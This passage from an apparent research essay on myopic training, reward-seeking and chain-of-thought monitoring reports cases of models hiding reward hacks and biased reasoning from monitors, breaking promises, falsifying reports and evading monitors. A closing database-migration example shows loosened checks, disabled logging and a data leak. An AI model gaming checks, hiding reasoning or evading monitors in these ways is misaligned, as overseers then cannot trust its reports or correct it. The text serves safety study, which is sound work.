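The loan results are striking because the model trained in the ordinary way learned to use the applicant's nationality even though a monitor penalised any mention of it. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model learned to describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on nationality, which the monitor did not catch. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's decisions became much less accurate, while the MONA model's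 did not.

The protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In one version of the loan task, approval was based on the final decision a frozen copy of a model reached after completing the task. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in its wording, even though its training was myopic. In the camera environment, the agent could learn the intended behaviour from quite noisy approval if it optimised over a few more steps, but optimising over too many steps brought the camera trick back.

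MONA also reduces performance, because an agent will not learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a Go move by DeepMind's AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. In theory, though, perfect approval leads to the best possible policy, and approval based on an expert's policy leads to one at least as good as the expert's. MONA also does not prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing code that just returns the expected test answers. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

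In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) later replaced the ideal overseer with one that had learned to tell intended behaviour from hacking. In the original results for a neural network, the agent blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. With MONA and ideal approval, it never cheated and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With the best learned overseer, it also never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

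The absence of cheating is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and attributes the poor result to too little training. An agent that seldom succeeds at the task has probably had little opportunity to learn to cheat at it.

### What models learn from their rewards

MONA removes an incentive from training, but this doesn't determine which motives the model ends up with. Redwood Research argues in *Fitness-Seekers* that MONA favours models motivated only by the return on their current action over models motivated by the return on the whole episode, though it could also produce a mixture of other motives. A model motivated only by the return on its current action might be safer, since it is nearly impossible to seize power in one action.

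Redwood Research does not find myopia very reassuring, because a model might still cooperate across separate actions. Once it had gained control of the reward, it could reward the earlier actions that helped, while giving up almost nothing. In theory, reinforcement learning discourages this, but even a slight inclination toward mutually beneficial deals that require little sacrifice might be enough for the model to cooperate.

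Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested what models pursue. They took several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint, one on each of two sets of invented documents with opposite claims. In one set, the program that graded the model rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

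In one test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. The documents the early checkpoint had read had little effect on whether it kept its promise, but whether the late checkpoint did so depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a model that is honest mainly when it predicts that honesty will earn reward. Such a model could break its promise even if it were perfectly myopic, because the reward comes in the same episode. But the result doesn't show that the model was myopic. It may have pursued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to a later goal.

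*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), a follow-up from the same project, proposes telling these apart by changing the model's beliefs about whether the grader has any power over its long-term goals. A model that pleased the grader only when it believed the grader had such power would be acting for those goals. Like the button, this tests for non-myopia by changing what happens after the present episode.

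### Restricting agents that plan over long periods

If myopic training doesn't reliably produce safe agents, governments could instead restrict agents with long horizons, as *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposes. The paper defines a long-term planning agent as one that prefers plans it expects to serve its goal better over a long period. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind that pursues reward might do best by taking control of the reward and preventing people from interfering.

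They argue that testing cannot rule this out, because a capable agent might recognise the test and behave well, and a test that gave it a real chance to seize control would itself be dangerous. They therefore want governments to prevent developers from building long-term planning agents above a dangerous level of capability, judged partly by the resources used to train them.

The proposal avoids one weakness of the myopia argument, because it assumes only that capable agents with long-term goals are dangerous, not that agents with short-term goals are safe. But it is hard to decide which agents the proposal covers. Training records can show over how many steps a developer optimised reward, but a model trained to optimise reward one step at a time may still pursue a long-term goal if its user sets one and the agent program keeps repeating that goal in the model's input.

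Redwood Research suggests restricting reward-seeking agents more mildly, by giving each one a smaller task. An agent told to advance the whole frontier of AI might gain from undermining its developers' control, but one told to improve a single part of training within a limited budget has less to gain. This reduces efficiency somewhat, since many narrowly focused agents are likely to work together less well.

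### Whether shallow lookahead makes an agent safe

The experiments on deliberation mostly measure how many steps an agent takes into account, whereas the safety argument depends on the agent not valuing later outcomes. Suppose honesty gives an agent a reward of 3 now, while deceiving its overseer gives nothing now and 10 at the next step. An agent that doesn't look past the current step is honest because it overlooks the 10. If it learns about the later reward from a user, a web page or another agent, it may switch to deception. An agent that gives no weight to later rewards stays honest even when it knows about the 10.

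Researchers could use this difference as a test by stating the later reward in the prompt. Redwood Research considers promises of later reward a real danger, because an adversary could use them to get help from a reward-seeking agent.

Time preference isn't a reliable safeguard either, unless the agent gives the future no weight. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, deception that brings a gain fifty steps later is still worthwhile if the gain is more than about 200 times the immediate loss. For an agent that could gain lasting control of its own reward, the gain might be far larger. The patience of current models is also unstable, as the choice experiments showed.

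An agent that looks at most one step ahead may still be able to carry out a deceptive strategy of several steps if it learned the strategy over thousands of training episodes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tries many sequences of actions, and training strengthens early actions that led to later reward, so much of the planning happens during training. In the loan task, the model learned to write summaries that would help its later decision. It could write them out of learned habit, without working out that decision in advance.

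Shallow lookahead can also disappear with further training. The Sokoban networks learned to plan without any search procedure, and a language model trained on written search trees could change its chess move after looking further ahead. Developers want agents that can finish long projects, so they have a strong commercial reason to remove this limitation.

### Whether writing can restore long-range plans

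MONA's limit on training does not limit what a model can write. A step ends when the environment responds or gives a reward, so a reasoning trace fits within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write up to 4,096 tokens each time. A model with enough room could write a complete plan before taking its first action, including how to deceive its overseer ten steps later.

The case for MONA is that the model would have no reason to follow the plan, because training never reinforces a preparatory step for the reward it eventually brings. Farquhar and colleagues write that the agent may know how to carry out an undetectable trick but will not choose it. On this view, written reasoning may help the agent look further ahead without changing its goals.

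However, an agent may have goals that didn't come from this training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might give a model a lasting character that pursues reward hacks for other reasons. A user's request can also supply a long-term goal. In either case, written reasoning could help the model find a plan that serves the goal, even though MONA never rewarded such plans.

Reasoning might also change a model's goals. Redwood Research argues that if a mostly myopic model has some weak long-term goals, these may come to dominate when it reflects, because only they give it a reason to shape its future motives. A model that has learned to seek reward may also encounter a situation where no reward is available and have to work out what to do instead. If even one copy adopted a long-term goal, it could pass that goal on to others through shared notes or code.

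Redwood Research presents this prediction as speculation, and the experiments on time preference do not show that reasoning consistently makes models more patient. But those experiments are only weak evidence against the prediction, because answering questions about money is a poor substitute for reflecting at length on what to pursue.

An overseer may ask the agent to explain why its action is a good idea before deciding how much to approve it. Farquhar and colleagues note that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely. The agent has an incentive to write whatever earns approval, and a longer explanation gives it more room to mislead.

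The loan task would be a good test of how reasoning affects a model trained with MONA. After training, researchers could ask the model to make as many correct loan decisions as possible across a series of applications, once with thinking mode on and once with it off. They could then change only the applicants' nationality. If this affected the decisions only when the model had reasoned first, deliberation would have brought back a strategy that step-wise training had kept out.

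### Whether weak use of deep lookahead offers protection

In four-in-a-row, models often wrote out several moves ahead, but this hardly affected the move they chose. An agent with the same weakness would probably struggle to carry out a new plan to escape human control, because the plan might require it to anticipate people's reactions many steps ahead. It might also make visible mistakes first. In its work on fitness-seekers, Redwood Research expects developers to notice many reward-seeking models early, because these models care too little about later consequences to hide what they are doing.

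Myopia offers limited protection because many harmful actions don't require deep lookahead. A model can falsify a report or break a promise in one step. The work on time horizons suggests that agents can also complete long projects by dealing with one problem at a time, and a harmful project might proceed the same way. The four-in-a-row result also comes from one game and from models that are now at least a year old.

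Redwood Research argues that if developers keep training against the misbehaviour they notice, they may favour models that avoid being noticed, including models patient enough to wait. Developers would then be left with the models for which myopia offers the least protection.

A developer could still measure lookahead to estimate what an agent can currently do. But the measurements would have to include the longest reasoning the agent will be allowed in use, and the developer would have to repeat them after every round of training. Whatever the results, the developer would still need to test separately whether the agent cares about what happens after the current episode.

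## What the evidence means for overseeing long-running agents

If developers can't rely on agents being short-sighted, someone has to supervise them. A run of several hours may contain more actions than a person can check, so it would help to read the agent's plans as well. That only works if the agent writes down its plans and they are a good guide to what it does.

### Plans kept in words

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make an optimistic case for supervising agents this way. They describe a language agent as a language model plus files that record its beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language. A program passes entries from these files to the model, which uses them to write the next plan. In Smallville, a simulated town of such agents, one resident wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking people to vote for him. An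 overseer can explain his behaviour by reading his files, much as we explain a person's behaviour by their reasons.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini start from an estimate that, if somebody builds human-level AI, there is about a 10% chance that people catastrophically lose control of it. They argue that language agents should lower this estimate roughly tenfold, partly because such agents are easier to understand. But the program that runs the agent only ensures that the model receives the plan, and the model may not follow it. The model may not even reread what it wrote, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to do with its daily summaries in Vending-Bench.

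*Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues more cautiously for automated monitors that read reasoning traces and flag suspicious ones. When models cheat in training or obey malicious instructions on a website, their reasoning often shows it, with phrases such as "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. A model may reveal its plans because it tends to write them down, which training could change, or because it can't do the task without writing out its reasoning.

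### When a model has to write its plan

The argument from necessity relies on the fixed depth of a forward pass. If a model can work through ten dependent steps silently, as GPT-6 Astra did with chained lookups, then a forty-step plan requires it to write down at least three intermediate results, which a monitor can read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying itself elsewhere, probably require such extended reasoning.

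Experiments on silent planning give this argument some support, since Astra's horizon was very short when it worked on look-ahead puzzles without written reasoning. A plan that depends on how several people will react over the next week is probably too long for even Astra to work out without writing.

However, the reasoning the agent writes down may not reveal its purpose. The three intermediate results could be a date, a file name and an administrator's name, while the agent never writes down the purpose that connects them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* acknowledges that a trace may contain only harmless-looking reasoning even when the task is hard.

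Long-running agents also need text as memory. Once the early part of a run drops out of the model's context, the hidden states from that part are lost too, so a plan made then can survive only in notes, files or other changes to the environment. An overseer should read these as well as the reasoning traces. But an agent doesn't have to store a plan it can work out again. The grid-world agent planned every move afresh, and an agent with the same goal and information could reach the same plan each day without writing it down.

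An agent that deals with one problem at a time may have no long-range plan. A monitor that looks for such plans would then find nothing suspicious, even if the result was harmful.

The protection that comes from models needing to write out their reasoning also shrinks as they do more without writing. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

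OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Models that predict text better, and models with some newer architectures, reason better without writing their reasoning down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can also give models more control over what they write in their reasoning. How well a model reasons without writing and how much it controls its written reasoning are both imperfect proxies for how well a monitor will do.

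Some effects go in the other direction. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had little control over their written reasoning, and less when they reasoned for longer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that developers can train models to write more informative reasoning, though it is unclear how well the improvement persists after further training.

A developer that wants to rely on monitoring also needs to know what its model can do without writing out its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes that developers establish that a model can't cause a catastrophe through single forward passes alone. Tests of how well the model can plan ahead without written reasoning would be part of this.

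### When the text gives the wrong reasons

An agent can write out a long plan and still mislead an overseer about why it acts. In the grid world, the model usually settled on a move hundreds of tokens before its text reached a conclusion, so someone who reads only the conclusion may be reading a justification for a choice already made. In four-in-a-row, deleting the paragraphs about later moves hardly changed the models' choices, so an overseer has little reason to expect that a model would choose differently if it foresaw a different reply.

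An agent's written reasoning is most dangerous when it reassures the overseer, because an agent that foresees a problem may not act to avoid it. The Gemma2 agents often calculated which button was best and then pressed another. Similarly, an agent might write that deleting an old table could break next month's invoices and then delete it anyway. The warning is still useful, because the overseer can use it to stop the deletion.

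Overseers could test which parts of a trace matter by borrowing methods from these experiments, such as cutting the trace short or editing a stated reason. Doing this for every action in a long run would be impractical, but it may be worth doing before an irreversible one.

### Google's accidental penalty

Training can also change what a model writes without improving what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example from Google's safety work on a new model. In one training run, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

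Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of cases in which the model didn't mention the hack rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

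Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, say, from 100 to 126. The number that the model openly discussed would fall from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not discuss would rise from 11 to 46. An overseer who counted only the discussed hacks would see a slight improvement, although the model was cheating more.

This was one small run and not part of any production model. But Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

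The necessity argument gives little assurance here. A model that cheats on a programming test has to write the code, and may have to reason about how the test works, but it doesn't have to write that it is cheating. The penalty could remove the admission without removing any step the model needs.

Anthropic and OpenAI have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function and affected three Claude models. At OpenAI, some of the models that graded training runs could also read the reasoning. OpenAI's analysis found no damage to monitorability, and Redwood Research mostly agrees with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Exposing reasoning to a grader may therefore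 do little harm in some runs, perhaps depending on what the grader rewards.

Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not be enough either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports toy experiments in which penalising a model's output for admitting a form of cheating also removed the admission from its reasoning. Baum (2026) argues on theoretical grounds in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that rewarding results can favour self-serving reasoning even if nobody scores the reasoning.

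### Whether longer runs are easier to monitor

A long run gives a monitor more text to read, and so more chances to spot a hidden goal. If every step had an independent 5% chance of revealing the goal, a run of 60 steps would reveal it 95% of the time. But false alarms accumulate in the same way, so *Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad runs it flags by the share of good runs it clears. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad runs and clears 95% of the good ones scores about 0.86.

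In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) used this score to study models that carried out a hidden side task along with their main one. They compared an ordinary model with a version that had unusual control over its written reasoning. The version with more control was harder to monitor, but the difference was smaller when the side task required written reasoning (0.07) than when it didn't (0.16).

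With a larger model working as an agent over many turns, monitoring generally became more reliable as runs got longer. When nobody had told the agent to hide anything, the score approached the maximum of 1 in the longest runs. This fits the necessity argument, but the number of steps partly depends on the task, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found what looks like the opposite. Monitorability was lower on larger logic puzzles and harder science questions, and it fell when a small model was trained with longer responses. One suggested reason is that when a question is too hard, the model may use a hint from the prompt without mentioning it.

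The two results are compatible if a monitor's chance of catching misbehaviour depends on how much reasoning the misbehaviour itself requires. A long hidden side task takes a lot of work, and the model has to write some of it down. A harder puzzle makes the honest solution longer, but copying a hint is as easy as before. The length of an agent's run is therefore a poor guide to whether a monitor would catch it taking a one-step shortcut.

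The monitor may also do worse on long runs. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested whether monitors could spot another customer's data in sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two of the seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but close to chance on long ones. These monitors read conversations, not reasoning traces, but a monitor that reads reasoning could have the same trouble finding one revealing sentence among thousands.

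### When to review a long task

Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new database, which takes 200 actions over two days. Several things go wrong:

- At action 5, the agent looks at a few records, finds a field called "consent" empty and designs the new database without it. In older records, the field shows which customers have refused marketing emails.
- The agent should copy only records that pass a set of checks. When some fail, it loosens one check at action 60, another at action 85 and another at action 110, until almost everything passes.
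- It creates a temporary account at action 30, lets the account change live records at action 90, and turns off detailed logging at action 150 because the disk is full. Each action has a sensible reason, but now anyone who uses that account can change records without leaving a log.
- At action 170, it sends a customer's details to the wrong person.

A person or a monitor could review the whole plan before the agent starts, review every action before it takes effect, or stop the agent at a few checkpoints.

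| Failure | Whole plan at the start | Every action | Checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early lock-in: the missing consent field | Can catch it if the plan lists the fields | Can catch it at action 5, but later actions all fit the design | Catches it late, after other work depends on it |
| Drift: looser and looser checks | Misses it, because the original checks were fine | May miss it, because each change is small | Catches it if the reviewer compares the checks with the originals |
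| Harmless-looking steps: account, access and logging | Misses them unless all three are in the plan | Misses them if the reviewer sees one action at a time | Catches them if the reviewer looks at their combined effect |
| One harmful action: the message | Misses it | Catches it before the message goes out | Catches it in time only if there is a checkpoint just before it |

Reviewing the plan takes little effort and happens before anything depends on a bad assumption. But to catch the missing field, the reviewer needs to see the assumption behind it, so the agent should list its assumptions and how it checked them. Plan review also works only for agents that make a plan and keep to it, not agents that choose one tool call at a time. A written plan may influence the agent less over time, so the program should keep the approved version in the model's input and notify the reviewer of any change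 to the plan.

Reviewing every action takes more work than any other option. If the reviewer wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, a run of 200 has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Most actions also don't need this much attention. In one run described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the agent took 98 actions, but only two changed anything outside the run: it renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Reviewing just those two could have prevented the damage with about a fiftieth as many reviews, provided the program could recognise them in advance.

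Checkpoints are the best option for catching drift and steps that are harmful only in combination, because the reviewer can compare the present state with the original instructions. But if checkpoints came every 50 actions, the agent would build on the missing field for 45 actions before anyone looked. Some checkpoints are better placed where mistakes become hard to fix, such as after the agent designs the database and before the company switches over to it.

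The reviewer at a checkpoint also needs help tracking how suspicious actions add up. Xu cites a study of attacks spread over a series of code changes, in which a monitor that tracked suspicious build-up detected the attacks much better than monitors that were just given more of the accumulated changes. Adding such tracking to a group of monitors cut the share of gradual attacks that went undetected from 93% to 47%. In the database example, the program could keep a running list of every account, permission and disabled safeguard, so that the reviewer doesn't have to find actions 30, 90 and 150 among all the others.

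Telling the monitor what to look for also helps. In one of Xu's tests, the leaked value was obviously of the wrong type, such as a blood group in a delivery address field. Monitors averaged about 59% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Telling them to check whether the value suited the field raised this to 84%. At a checkpoint, asking the monitor whether the checks are still the original ones is therefore likely to work better than asking whether the run looks safe.

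Checkpoints might also improve the agent's work. In the running-sum test, mistakes in the history caused new ones, so correcting an agent's mistakes at a checkpoint could prevent later ones.

Researchers could compare these schedules by planting the same failures in recorded runs of 50, 200 and 800 actions and giving every reviewer the same amount of reading time. They could measure how many failures reviewers catch under each schedule and how many actions the agent takes after a failure before a reviewer notices it. Repeating the comparison without the reasoning traces would show how much the traces help reviewers who already have a record of the agent's actions, and whether they help more or less as runs get longer.
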